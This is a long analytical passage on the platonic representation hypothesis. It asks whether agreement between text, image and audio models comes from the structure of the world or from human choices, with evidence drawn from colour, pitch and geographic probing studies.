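Most text contains no explicit tests, but its choice of words still links form to meaning. In a passage that Ramidi and Scharp quote, Søgaard explains why vectors learned from text should resemble our representations of the world. People tend to use words together when the things those words refer to occur together "in our experience". Someone describing a hiking trip, for example, is likely to mention mountains, trails and camping. These words therefore get similar vectors, and the things they refer to are also closely connected in our minds.

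Ramidi and Scharp extend this causal chain to photographs and recordings and conclude that models agree because each kind of data reflects the same experienced world. They add that words like "the" and "if" don't need to refer to anything, since they can belong to a language that, as a whole, is connected to the world.

Søgaard also argues that a language model has to learn these patterns, because it is too small to memorise more than a fraction of its training text. To fill in missing words in passages it has not stored, it needs knowledge of how things are related, for example that someone who buys a car has bought a vehicle. This supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that the relations come from the world, because a model would also need to learn people's mistaken beliefs to predict what they write.

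Word patterns can also differ from patterns in the world even when every sentence is true. Bender and Koller give the example that nearly all dogs have four legs, but people rarely say so because everyone already knows.

A hypothetical calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a flock has 950 white sheep and 50 black ones. Writers mention the colour of only 2% of the white sheep, or 19, because they find them unremarkable. They mention the colour of 60% of the black ones, or 30. Black sheep make up 5% of the flock but 30 of the 49 mentions of colour, or 61%. A model that learned only from these mentions would associate sheep more strongly with black than with white, because the mentions reflect what people find worth mentioning as well as the sheep themselves.

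### An octopus with a camera

The chain that Søgaard describes suggests a way for the octopus to learn what some words refer to. Ramidi and Scharp imagine giving it a camera. It could compute vectors for its pictures, look for a transformation that makes their arrangement match that of the words, and use the transformation to connect words with pictures.

The three words compared near the start show how this could work. "Cat" and "kitten" had a similarity of 0.96, "kitten" and "truck" 0.28, and "cat" and "truck" 0. Suppose the octopus has three unlabelled groups of pictures, P, Q and R. The similarity between P and Q is 0.28, between Q and R 0.96, and between P and R 0. These numbers match the words' similarities only if P shows trucks, Q kittens and R cats, so the octopus can work out which word goes with which group without ever seeing a caption.

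Real similarities fit much less neatly, and even ten categories can be matched in more than 3.6 million ways. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues nevertheless matched vision and language models without paired data. With ten classes, they could check every possible matching, and they matched up to 100% of the classes correctly. A more scalable version correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image set, where guessing would give 10%.

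In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with no connection between the two. They consider it absurd to expect the model to answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", because the training data lacks the necessary link. The matching results suggest that the two arrangements can supply part of that link. But counting the jumping dogs is much harder than matching ten categories, and working out why someone asked is harder still.

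Bender and Koller saw a similar risk to their argument in machine translation. Some systems learn to translate between two languages from separate texts, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their view that a model can't learn meaning from form. Alternatively, they thought, accurate translation might not require understanding. Søgaard prefers the first conclusion. He argues that if models had learned only how words relate to other words, researchers could not use them to extract bilingual dictionaries without supervision.

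Søgaard's argument depends on what counts as "reference". He calls reference weak if it relates a model's words to some representation of the world, and strong if it relates them to the world as it is in itself. He claims to have evidence only for weak reference. A match between a text model and an image model links one representation to another, much as a bilingual dictionary links English to French, two languages that both come from people. Someone who thinks that models inherit the arrangement of their representations from people can therefore accept all of this evidence.

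Huh and colleagues draw a more hopeful comparison with William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by vision alone. They expect that the person could not at first, but could soon connect what they saw with what they already knew from touch. They cite research finding that children born blind who gained sight learned this quickly. A sphere feels and looks round whatever anyone calls it, which means much of the link between touch and sight comes from the world. A text model has no equivalent of touch, because it has access only to what people wrote about spheres.

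### Inherited reference

Some philosophers, known as externalists, think a person can use a word to refer to something they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view to language models. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name would not refer to anyone.

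Mandelkern and Linzen say the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. People can also rely on experts. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still refers to beeches by the word "beech", because they use it for the kind of tree that experts call a beech. A language model's training data also contains words with a history, so the model might inherit their reference without any contact with the things they refer to.

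Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models belong to the community in the required sense. One obstacle is that a speaker may have to intend to use a word as others use it. They suggest that an implicit intention, of the kind we attribute to young children, could be enough, but they do not claim that models have one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses this objection, noting that for Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, a speaker borrows a word's reference only by intending to defer to others. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposing internalist tradition, which locates meaning in the speaker's mind. Søgaard takes an intermediate position. He thinks a model's internal arrangement naturally fixes what colour words refer to, while a history of use more naturally fixes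 what proper names refer to.

Whoever is right, inherited reference cannot explain why two kernels agree. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example, people on another planet speak a language that seems identical to English, but the liquid they call "water" has a different chemical composition from ours. Externalists hold that the word refers to a different substance there. Before anyone discovered the chemistry, writers on both planets could have produced exactly the same text. Models trained on the two collections would have the same vectors and the same kernel, despite the difference in reference.

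### What else the link carries

Luke's sentence gave him both a name for Peano and a false belief about Peano. A model can acquire both from text too. For centuries, many people classed whales as fish and wrote about both in connection with nets, catches and the sea. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model trained only on such writing might refer to whales and still class them as fish. Several such models would agree with one another, but their agreement would be evidence only of what the writers believed about whales.

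The link that lets a text model learn about the world therefore also lets it inherit human categories. Defenders of the world-structure explanation need this link, because without it, it would be hard to explain how a model could learn about fruit from recipes, but they cannot then assume that the model learns only the facts about fruit. The link also complicates the case for inherited bias, because writing rich enough to transmit people's categories is probably rich enough to transmit many of the facts that led people to adopt them. Later text about whales, for example, also contains the evidence that changed people's minds, such as the fact that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk.

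### Captions, labels and CLIP

If captions connect form with meaning, a vision model that learns from them should agree more closely with text models. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, aligned more closely with language models than the models trained on labels or on pictures alone did.

The simplest interpretation is that captions gave CLIP some of the structure of human descriptions. Huh and colleagues mention that CLIP's training also contributes, because it rewards the model for capturing only the information that pictures and words share. Training therefore does less to make CLIP represent details that no caption mentions, which could otherwise reduce its agreement with text. The models also learned from different collections of images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

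CLIP's alignment dropped after it was fine-tuned on ImageNet classes. This comparison is more controlled because both versions started as the same network. ImageNet classes are also human categories, so if alignment depended simply on how much human categorisation a vision model had absorbed, fine-tuning should not have reduced it.

A likely reason is that labels contain less information than captions. Two photographs of the same breed of dog, one on a beach and one on a sofa, get the same label but different captions. Training on labels encourages an image model to represent the photographs alike, while a language model would probably represent their captions differently. The experiment did not test this explanation, and any narrow training might have had a similar effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that human labels of any kind bring image and text models closer together.

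Captions are clearly not necessary for an image model to agree with a language model, though Gyges's claim that training on them "barely makes a difference" understates the result for CLIP. DINOv2-base, which learned without captions or labels, scored 0.135 with a language model in *Back into Plato's Cave*, while the highest score in the original experiment was 0.16. The figures come from different studies and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that captions increase an agreement that already exists without them.

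### How much agreement the argument covers

How far the link between form and meaning can explain agreement depends on what the two models learned from.

| Models compared | Human link in the training data | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Two text models | People wrote the text for both | All of the agreement |
| A text model and CLIP | Captions connect words with pictures | Much of it, including some fine detail |
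| A text model and an image classifier | Labels connect category names with pictures | Agreement about the labelled categories |
| A text model and an image model without labels or captions | People wrote the text, but nobody described the pictures to the model | Only the text model's side |

The table gives upper limits, since two text models could also agree because their writers described the same world accurately.

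Gyges denies that the link between form and meaning in training data accounts for every case, partly because models trained only on text can compress images and speech. This is weak evidence about shared concepts. To compress a file, a model has to predict each piece from the preceding ones, and it may be able to do that with a general skill at finding patterns such as repetition and gradual change, whatever the file represents.

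Gyges's other example is much stronger. It is an image model that agrees with a text model despite never having seen a label, so captions and class labels cannot have taught it how people name or group things. Anyone who attributes this agreement to human influence has to show how people's choices could have shaped the pictures themselves.

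## How human choices enter images and recordings that carry no labels

Image models trained without captions or class labels pose a serious problem for the inherited-bias explanation, because they still represent things similarly to text models. Their training is self-supervised, meaning the task comes from the pictures themselves. In DINO, a widely used self-supervised method, a network learns to produce matching outputs for two different crops of the same picture.

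People may still have influenced a model trained on unlabeled images in less obvious ways. They designed the camera, decided what to photograph, assembled the training set and chose the pictures for the comparison with text.

### Agreement without labels

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems in Image-Word Representations*, compared models trained with and without labels. They chose 80 ImageNet categories, 20 each of birds, mammals, vehicles, and fruit and vegetables. For each model, they averaged its vectors for 100 pictures per category and ranked all 3,160 pairs of categories by similarity. They did the same for the category names using GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words occur near each other in Wikipedia and news text. Each model's score is the correlation between its ranking and the GloVe ranking, as in representational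 similarity analysis (RSA).

| Vision model | Training | Correlation with GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | None (random values) | 0.272 |
| Vision transformer | Labels | 0.312 |
| ResNet | DINO, no labels | 0.332 |
| ResNeXt | Labels | 0.396 |
| Vision transformer | DINO, no labels | 0.478 |
| Vision transformer | iBOT, no labels | 0.486 |
| Vision transformer | CLIP, captions | 0.646 |

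Among the vision transformers, those trained without labels clearly beat the one trained with them. Of the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ResNeXt, the one trained with labels did better, though their designs also differ slightly. With DINO training, the transformer scored 0.146 higher than the ResNet, a gap nearly as large as the transformers' gain from removing labels. The transformer also has more than three times as many parameters, so either its size or its design could explain the gap.

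The untrained network scored more than half as much as the DINO transformer. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) found a similar effect and offered an explanation in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. Pictures of related things often have similar colours in similar places, such as the green landscape behind farm animals. A random network roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so these similarities remain in its vectors. Only the part of the DINO transformer's score above the untrained network's 0.272 is evidence of what training added.

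Luo and colleagues also checked whether the similarities could identify the right word for each category. The pairings chosen with self-supervised transformers were over 95% correct, but those chosen with the untrained network were 89% correct. Many of the candidate pairings were already nearly right, which made the task much easier than matching from scratch.

Schnaus and colleagues did match from scratch. Their unsupervised classifier, which reached 51.1% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, works in four steps:

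1. Sort the vectors of all the pictures into ten clusters, without using labels.
2. Average the vectors in each cluster.
3. Assign the ten class names to the clusters so that the distances between clusters fit the distances between names as closely as possible.
4. Give every picture the name assigned to its cluster.

The third step minimises this sum over all pairs of clusters *i* and *j*:

Σ (distance between clusters i and j − distance between their assigned names)²

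The 51.1% is the best of six results, which come from pairing three vision models with two language models. DINOv2, a self-supervised model that learned without labels, scored 51.1% with one language model and 37.3% with the other. DeiT, which learned from labels, scored 45.4% and 26.8% with the same two, and CLIP scored about 29% with both. All six results are well above the 10% expected from guessing, and DINOv2 did best with each language model.

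An earlier paper, *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), reports that several methods for aligning image and text vectors without examples all failed, even though a linear map learned from examples worked. The methods may have failed because their searches missed the best assignment. Schnaus and colleagues found that methods that reached only a fairly good assignment often did little better than guessing, while the best possible assignment was mostly correct. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that two models have no structure in common.

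For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to select the classes on which the models agreed most closely. They accurately matched up to about 40 classes, which shows that such sets exist, but not that a typical set of 40 would match. As they added classes from CIFAR-100, DINOv2 fell behind CLIP and DeiT, which suggests that its representations align with text mainly for broad categories. Luo and colleagues similarly found that their self-supervised models did relatively poorly within each group, such as birds, and that the models' high overall scores came from relations across the groups.

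Agreement with language models also appears in another experiment, on newer image models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.215 between self-supervised models from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families and 23 language models, using 161 ImageNet class names.

### Cameras and microphones

Human influence begins with the equipment. Ramidi and Scharp point out that an ordinary photograph records only light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, the range human eyes detect. It stores that light in three colour channels, which suit the three types of colour receptor in the human eye. Lenses produce the kind of focus people like, and JPEG compression discards details people rarely notice. Similarly, sound is commonly recorded at 44,100 samples a second, which can capture frequencies up to about 22,000 hertz, slightly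 above the limit of human hearing.

These choices can make two models agree by leaving the same things out of both sets of data. Most bats navigate by calls too high for people to hear. Ordinary recordings and most written descriptions of summer nights leave these calls out. An audio model and a text model might therefore both group bats with quiet animals, and their agreement would be due to the limits of human hearing.

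The equipment seems less likely to produce the rest of the agreement. A camera applies the same filter to oranges, lemons and trucks, so it does not determine which of them appear together. It can make two things look more alike by hiding a difference between them, but the shapes and textures that distinguish fruit from vehicles remain visible in many kinds of light.

The content of the pictures also seems to matter more than their appearance. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla found that agreement between image and text models survived changes to appearance alone but collapsed when they removed objects from the pictures or scrambled the word order. If the agreement depends on which objects are present, the people who choose what to photograph influence it more than the people who design cameras.

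### What people photograph

People usually photograph things they find interesting and can name, from about eye level, with the subject near the middle. ImageNet's builders added another layer of selection by collecting pictures to illustrate particular categories. More than a hundred of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, which reflects human interest in dogs more than their share of the animal kingdom. Every model in Luo and colleagues' main comparison was trained on ImageNet, except CLIP and the untrained network. The self-supervised models were trained without the category names, but on pictures that people had chosen to fit those names.

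Later training sets are larger but still selected. Meta's researchers built the one for DINOv2 by searching a huge pool of web images for pictures similar to those in curated collections, including ImageNet. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that the images for DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, come mainly from public Instagram posts. People take and post such pictures for others to look at.

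This selection matters especially for methods that compare crops. If a dog fills most of a photograph, two crops will probably both show parts of the dog, and the network learns to represent an ear and a tail similarly. If a camera points at a random part of a room, one crop may show a table leg and the other a curtain, and the network learns to represent those similarly instead. The photographer chooses the edges of the picture, which determine what can be paired, as the time window does in the derivation by Huh and colleagues.

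Framing could therefore explain why self-supervised models separate the world into the objects that people name. It explains less well why the models represent some of those objects as alike. A network can learn that dogs and wolves are similar from their fur, legs and faces, which would look alike however people framed them. Centring a dog in one photograph and a wolf in another does not supply that information.

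Backgrounds are more ambiguous. Cows appear in front of grass partly because they eat it and partly because people like to photograph them in fields rather than in milking sheds. A model that represents cows and sheep as similar because both appear with grass has learned from both farming and photographers' habits. To separate these influences, researchers could train one copy of a network on composed photographs and another on the same number of randomly aimed frames from the same places. If the second copy's representations matched those of text models nearly as well as the first's did, composition could not be the main source of the match.

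### Writing inside the pictures

Unlabelled pictures can also contain language, such as shop signs, packaging, book covers and jokes written across photographs, which an image model receives as pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether models trained on such pictures learn anything about what the words mean. They printed 1,481 words and names, along with some invented words, on 96 background photographs. For each word, they measured how the model's vector differed from its vector for a version with a scrambled patch in place of the letters.

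In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 0.6% by chance. CLIP, which learned from captions, reached 55%. "Berlin" can't be inferred from the spelling of "Germany", so the DINOv3 models must have learned the connection from their training pictures. They also grouped brands by industry, but were much worse at synonyms.

One of the models even represented some printed words as similar to the things they name. For over half of 200 class names, it placed the printed word closer to pictures of the right class than to pictures of any of the other 999 classes. This held when the group used only class pictures in which they had detected no writing.

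Gjølbye and colleagues could not determine how the models learned this. The models might associate a word with the objects around it, such as "tiger" on a zoo sign with the animal nearby, or with other words in the same picture. In either case, people have supplied something close to a caption, so DINOv3's agreement with text models is weaker evidence against inherited bias than the absence of labels suggests.

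But DINOv2 showed no such knowledge. None of its three versions did better than an untrained network at grouping words by category, and they almost never placed a capital near its country. Since DINOv2 also agrees with text models about pictures, that agreement cannot require knowledge of written words. Retraining DINOv3 without any pictures that contain visible writing would be a further check.

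### The choice of test items

After training, people choose which pictures and words to compare. CIFAR-10 contains six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Suppose two models shared only the distinction between animals and vehicles. Matching classes at random within each group would get one right on average, whatever the group's size, for a total of two out of ten, or 20%. That is a better baseline for Schnaus and colleagues' result than 10%. DINOv2 still exceeded it with both language models, so the match must have depended on some finer distinctions.

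Human choices also enter through averaging. Luo and colleagues used labels to decide which pictures to average, and so did Schnaus and colleagues in every test except the unsupervised classifier. Averaging removes much of what distinguishes one picture of a lemon from another and keeps what the pictures have in common. This makes a category easier to compare with a single word, even if the model would not have grouped the pictures that way on its own.

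Labels can also enter through a classifier fitted after training. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, networks with randomly reset layers still reached an alignment of 0.174 with language models when read through a fitted classifier, compared with only 0.140 for the trained networks. The paper's score of 0.215 avoids this problem because it came from the networks' activations, without a classifier.

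Choosing the test categories in advance cannot make two models with unrelated arrangements match better than chance, but it can make agreement look broader than it is. On a test of birds, mammals, vehicles and fruit, models can match by capturing large differences that almost any useful representation would capture. Such a test also omits everything that people find hard to name.

Researchers could reduce this influence by using a fixed rule to choose pictures, such as taking one frame every ten minutes from cameras at random locations. But to compare an image model with a text model, they would still need a word or description for every frame, and someone would have to decide what to mention. Only comparisons that don't involve text avoid this human contribution.

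### The design of the models

Human preferences may also affect the networks themselves. Huh and colleagues mention researchers' wish for human-like systems and the "hardware lottery", the idea that a design may succeed because it suits the available chips. Transformers suit current hardware well and now dominate work on both language and images, so part of the agreement between models might come from a shared architecture. The gap between the ResNet and the transformer in Luo and colleagues' results fits this possibility, but their difference in size could also explain it.

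Labels can influence a self-supervised model even if they play no part in its training. Developers usually test how well such a model's vectors separate pictures with different labels, then keep the designs and settings that do best. A method that grouped pictures in a useful but unfamiliar way would score badly and might never be published.

Selecting among designs probably has a limited effect on the details. Choosing the best of 1,000 designs conveys at most about 10 bits, whereas matching ten names to ten clusters takes about 22. Selection could favour a general tendency, such as relying on shape more than texture, which would affect how the network represents everything. But like the rest of the training recipe, it could not by itself specify that lemons belong near oranges.

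### Video from a child's head camera

One way to reduce the influence of photographers is to train a model on video that nobody composed. Luo and colleagues used models trained from scratch on recordings from a camera worn on one child's head, which captured whatever was in front of the child, often with no clear subject in the middle of the frame. Two vision networks, a transformer and a ResNeXt, learned from the video using the DINO method. A small language model learned from transcripts of speech directed at the child.

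Luo and colleagues compared the models on 22 concepts, including "crib", "stairs", "ball" and "hand". The two vision models' correlations with the language model were only 0.166 and 0.153. About a quarter of the mismatched pairings the researchers tried scored higher than the correct one. They conclude that models may need more data, stronger built-in assumptions or some supervision to reach agreement from such realistic input.

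However, their other results suggest that the main problem was the child's word vectors rather than the vision models. When the group kept the same vision models but replaced the child's word vectors with GloVe, which was trained on a vast amount of adult writing, the correlations rose to 0.460 and 0.523, similar to those of the models trained on ImageNet. The correct pairing then had a higher correlation than about 98% and 99% of the mismatched ones. The transcripts of speech to one child were probably too limited to give the words a rich arrangement, whereas the video was enough for the vision models to agree with GloVe.

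This is some of the best evidence that careful composition is not necessary for agreement between images and text. But the test covered only 22 concepts, and the group did not report the score of an untrained network on these pictures. In the ImageNet test, the untrained transformer reached 0.272, so a good part of the 0.460 might again come from raw similarities between images. People also selected and labelled the test frames, and a camera on a child's head is not aimed at random, because children turn towards faces, toys and moving things, and adults hold up objects for them to look at.

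The video also shows a home, which people had arranged before recording began. Chairs stand near tables because people sit down to eat, and cribs are in bedrooms because babies sleep there. A model can learn these patterns accurately from unselected video, and a text model can learn them from descriptions of homes. The patterns are part of the world, but people put them there, and randomly aimed cameras in the same rooms would record them too. Video from a forest or the seabed would mostly avoid them, so it would better test whether image models agree with text about things that people did not arrange.

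## Tests on colour, sound and place, where physics and human perception differ

A better test of the two explanations uses a domain where physical structure and human perception differ, and where researchers can measure both. Photographs of farms and videos of homes are poor tests because the world and the human view of it lead to nearly the same arrangement of representations. Where the two differ, a model that matches the physical structure favours the world-structure explanation, while one that matches the perceptual structure favours inherited bias.

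Colour is the main case. Lights of a single wavelength form a line from violet, at about 400 nanometres, to red, at about 700, but people arrange hues in a circle. Violet looks more like red to us than green does, although green lies between them on the line. Purples such as magenta, which no single wavelength produces, close the circle. We see magenta when light contains both long and short wavelengths, because our eyes reduce all light to the responses of three types of cone.

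### Colour in text

A language model trained only on text can learn about colour only from what people write. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared three such models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. They took the 18 most common words that 51 people had used to name 330 colour chips, and averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips each word named. They also put each word into sentences about ordinary objects and averaged the vectors the models produced for it. They then compared how similar the colour words were to one another in CIELAB and in each model.

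In these sentences, the best layer of BERT, one of the models, had a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB. This means that, given two pairs of colours, BERT and CIELAB agreed on which pair was more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement is modest, but it disappeared when the group shuffled the colours. Counts of which words occur near each colour word reached a correlation of 0.17, so basic word statistics already capture part of the pattern.

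The group did not compare the models with wavelength, but their result for violet helps to show whether BERT follows wavelength or perception. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet's nearest neighbours include pink and orange, and aqua is among the furthest colours. By wavelength, violet is much closer to aqua than to orange, so BERT follows perception here. However, violet, lavender, pink and orange are also names of plants or fruit, so BERT could represent the words as similar for reasons unrelated to colour.

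Human interests may also have affected the results. Warm colours matched CIELAB better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues tentatively connect this with an earlier finding by Gibson and colleagues that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they care about are more often warm-coloured, while backgrounds are more often cool. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched less well.

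*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found the circle more directly. It reduced an OpenAI model's text embeddings of colour words to three dimensions, and the words formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, with purple between red and blue.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how word statistics can produce such a loop. Suppose six colour words are equally spaced around the colour wheel, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair depends only on how many steps apart the words are: 0.5 for one step, −0.5 for two and −1 for three. If we place the words at 60-degree intervals on a circle of radius 1, the inner product of every pair equals its PMI, because the cosines of 60, 120 and 180 degrees are 0.5, −0.5 and −1. If PMI depended on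 distance along a line instead, the ends of the curve would not meet.

The explanation applies whatever caused the pattern of word use. The pattern for names of months comes from the calendar and the Earth's orbit. The pattern for hues probably comes from the writers' colour vision, since nothing about wavelength would lead people to write about red and violet in similar ways.

More recent models match CIELAB only weakly. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested five text-only models and one vision-language model on thousands of colour descriptions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) with CIELAB ranged from 0 to 0.2, peaked in the early or middle layers and collapsed towards the output. They conclude that text-only models learn the geometry of colour language, which is partly shared across languages,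 rather than the geometry of colour perception.

That conclusion may be too strong. Some of the descriptions, such as "garden's darkest night", have little to do with colour, and a model may reasonably place this one near other descriptions of gardens. Alignment was higher for the standard colour chips and lasted through more layers. At the layers where alignment peaked, the models reached 96.7% accuracy on a colour classification task. Information about colour can therefore be present even if it contributes little to the overall arrangement.

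### Colour in pixels

Huh and colleagues used colour to check their PMI derivation on real data. They sampled pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs and counted how often each pair of colours occurred within four pixels of each other. They treated each colour as a separate label, so having similar numerical codes could not affect the counts. They then looked for a three-dimensional layout in which colours with high PMI were close together. For text, they built similar layouts of 20 colour words from two language models' vectors.

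After rotation and rescaling, all three layouts roughly resembled CIELAB. The method works on photographs because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface under slightly different light, so similar colours occur together. Huh and colleagues cite the match as an example of convergence on real data, since pictures and text led to roughly the same representation.

But the recovered layout is the human perceptual one, a circle of hues, and ordinary photographs could hardly have produced a line of wavelengths. If we ignore brightness, only the proportions of a photograph's red, green and blue channels matter, and these fill a triangle. Its edges form the hue circle, running from red through yellow to green, through cyan to blue, and through magenta back to red. A sensor with two channels would give a line, and one with four, like the eyes of most birds, would give a solid whose outer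 surface has no single circle of hues. The circle therefore follows from the number of channels, and cameras have three because people have three types of cone.

Using three colour channels can also make physically different light look the same. A screen shows yellow by lighting its red and green elements together, but it emits little light at the wavelength of pure yellow. The screen's yellow can look identical to pure yellow light to people, and an ordinary camera records similar values for both.

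Researchers could test where the circle comes from by repeating the pixel experiment with images from spectral cameras, which divide light into dozens of narrow bands, and then with the same images reduced to three human-like channels. If the circle appeared with all the bands, it would probably come from the surfaces and the light, but if it appeared only after the reduction, it would come from the human-like channels.

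Nobody appears to have published this test. The closest work, *A Vision-Language Framework for Multispectral Scene Representation Using Language-Grounded Features* (2025), describes a model for images with bands beyond red, green and blue. The model outperformed another that received only the red, green and blue versions, which suggests that the extra bands contain useful information. But its training connected the images with captions and class labels, so the result cannot show how a model trained on the images alone would arrange them.

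Work on ordinary pictures has instead examined how closely models match human colour categories. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven vision models with COLIBRI, a colour model based on a survey of 2,496 people. In COLIBRI, a colour can belong partly to several categories, such as red and dark red. After the study removed the agreement that CIELAB distances could explain, the correlation was about 0.46 for two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. For the models trained with captions, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.28.

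This counts against the idea that vision models need human words to acquire human colour categories. However, part of the agreement may arise because COLIBRI calculates its categories from red, green and blue values, the same values that masked autoencoders learn to reproduce.

Language does seem to affect how other models represent colour. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that vision-language models arrange hues in a loop distorted towards colour-word categories, with the hues people call "green" packed tightly together.

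### Pitch and the other senses

Frequency also forms a line, but people hear two notes as especially alike if they are an octave apart, meaning that one has twice the frequency of the other. The note A at 440 hertz therefore sounds more like a note at 880 hertz than one at 831 hertz, although 831 is closer to 440. Psychologists picture pitch as a spiral, in which every note lies directly above the one an octave lower.

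Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were. The best correlations with human data were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The models' similarity ratings for pitch rose sharply at the octave and produced a spiral, and their ratings for colour produced a wheel.

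These ratings match human perception, but they are weak evidence about how the models arrange things internally. The prompts described a task that people had done and included three human ratings as examples, so the models could have been predicting human answers. When asked to explain its pitch ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios, which any music textbook covers. For colour, the group converted wavelengths into codes for red, green and blue before giving them to the models, so the input already had the three channels that produce a circle.

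*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) later compared models' and people's ratings of how strongly words are associated with each sense. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's, although GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people did for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body. Because the ratings cover only which senses a word involves, they do not test whether models follow the physical or the perceptual order within a sense.

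The similarity that people hear between tones an octave apart is partly due to the sound itself. A string or a voice produces frequencies at multiples of the lowest one, and each tone in the pitch experiment had ten of these frequencies. For a tone at 440 hertz, they run from 440 to 4,400. Five of them also belong to the tone an octave higher, at 880 hertz, but none belong to the tone at 831 hertz.

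Musical custom can arrange the same notes differently. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) computed vectors for the 24 major and minor chords from how often they appeared near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. The chords formed the circle of fifths, in which C major is next to G major, seven semitones higher, and far from C-sharp major, only one semitone higher. This layout reflects which chords Bach used together. In their theory, as in the one by Karkada and colleagues, the arrangement follows the symmetry of the data, whether that symmetry comes from nature or from a composer.

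### Maps of the Earth and the sky

A place's position does not depend on anyone's senses. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world. They fitted a linear probe, which estimates latitude and longitude as weighted sums of a model's activations, and tested it on names left out of the fitting. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in coordinates. Separate probes explained 86% for places in the United States and 36% for places in New York City, many of them obscure.

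Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model could produce the worldwide result without representing space. If its activations recorded only which country a place was in, the probe could learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, they fitted probes without any places from one country and tried them on that country. The error, which is 0.5 for random guesses, rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence for a real map, because features for larger regions could produce the same result.

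Later studies have found similar maps with other models and methods. *More than Correlation* (2023) recovered coordinates from DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a more flexible probe to find a map of the United States in a small Llama 2 model. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) obtained only approximate positions, and the names it used included the country, which makes it harder to rule out the simpler explanation.

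Karkada and colleagues show that even simple word vectors contain such a map, because writers mention nearby places together more often than distant ones. The map therefore reflects real distances on Earth, although it is learned from text that people wrote.

The night sky is an intermediate case. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) used linear regression to estimate the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects from language models' activations. Storan and colleagues also recovered rougher positions from word counts in just four astronomy books, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true directions.

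The stars' positions are physical, but they are directions as seen from Earth. The stars of Orion look close together even though some are several times as far away as others, and an observer near another star would see a different arrangement. The prompts in the original study were about how close stars appear in the sky, so the result does not show whether the models also represent the stars' distances.

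### Errors in the maps

If people influence these maps, the errors should depend on how much people write about a place. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) found that probes worked better for countries whose names appeared more often in the training data, and that larger models did not remove the difference. In *GPSBench* (2026), models scored 14.7% for North America and 11.0% for Western Europe on a task that connects coordinates with places, but only 2.6% for South Asia. This gap vanished on a task where the models only had to distinguish places with the same name.

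Famous landmarks may also shift where a model places a nearby site. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) asked GPT-4o repeatedly for the coordinates of one site in Innsbruck, Austria. The average answer was about 214 metres too far north, probably because of other landmarks nearby.

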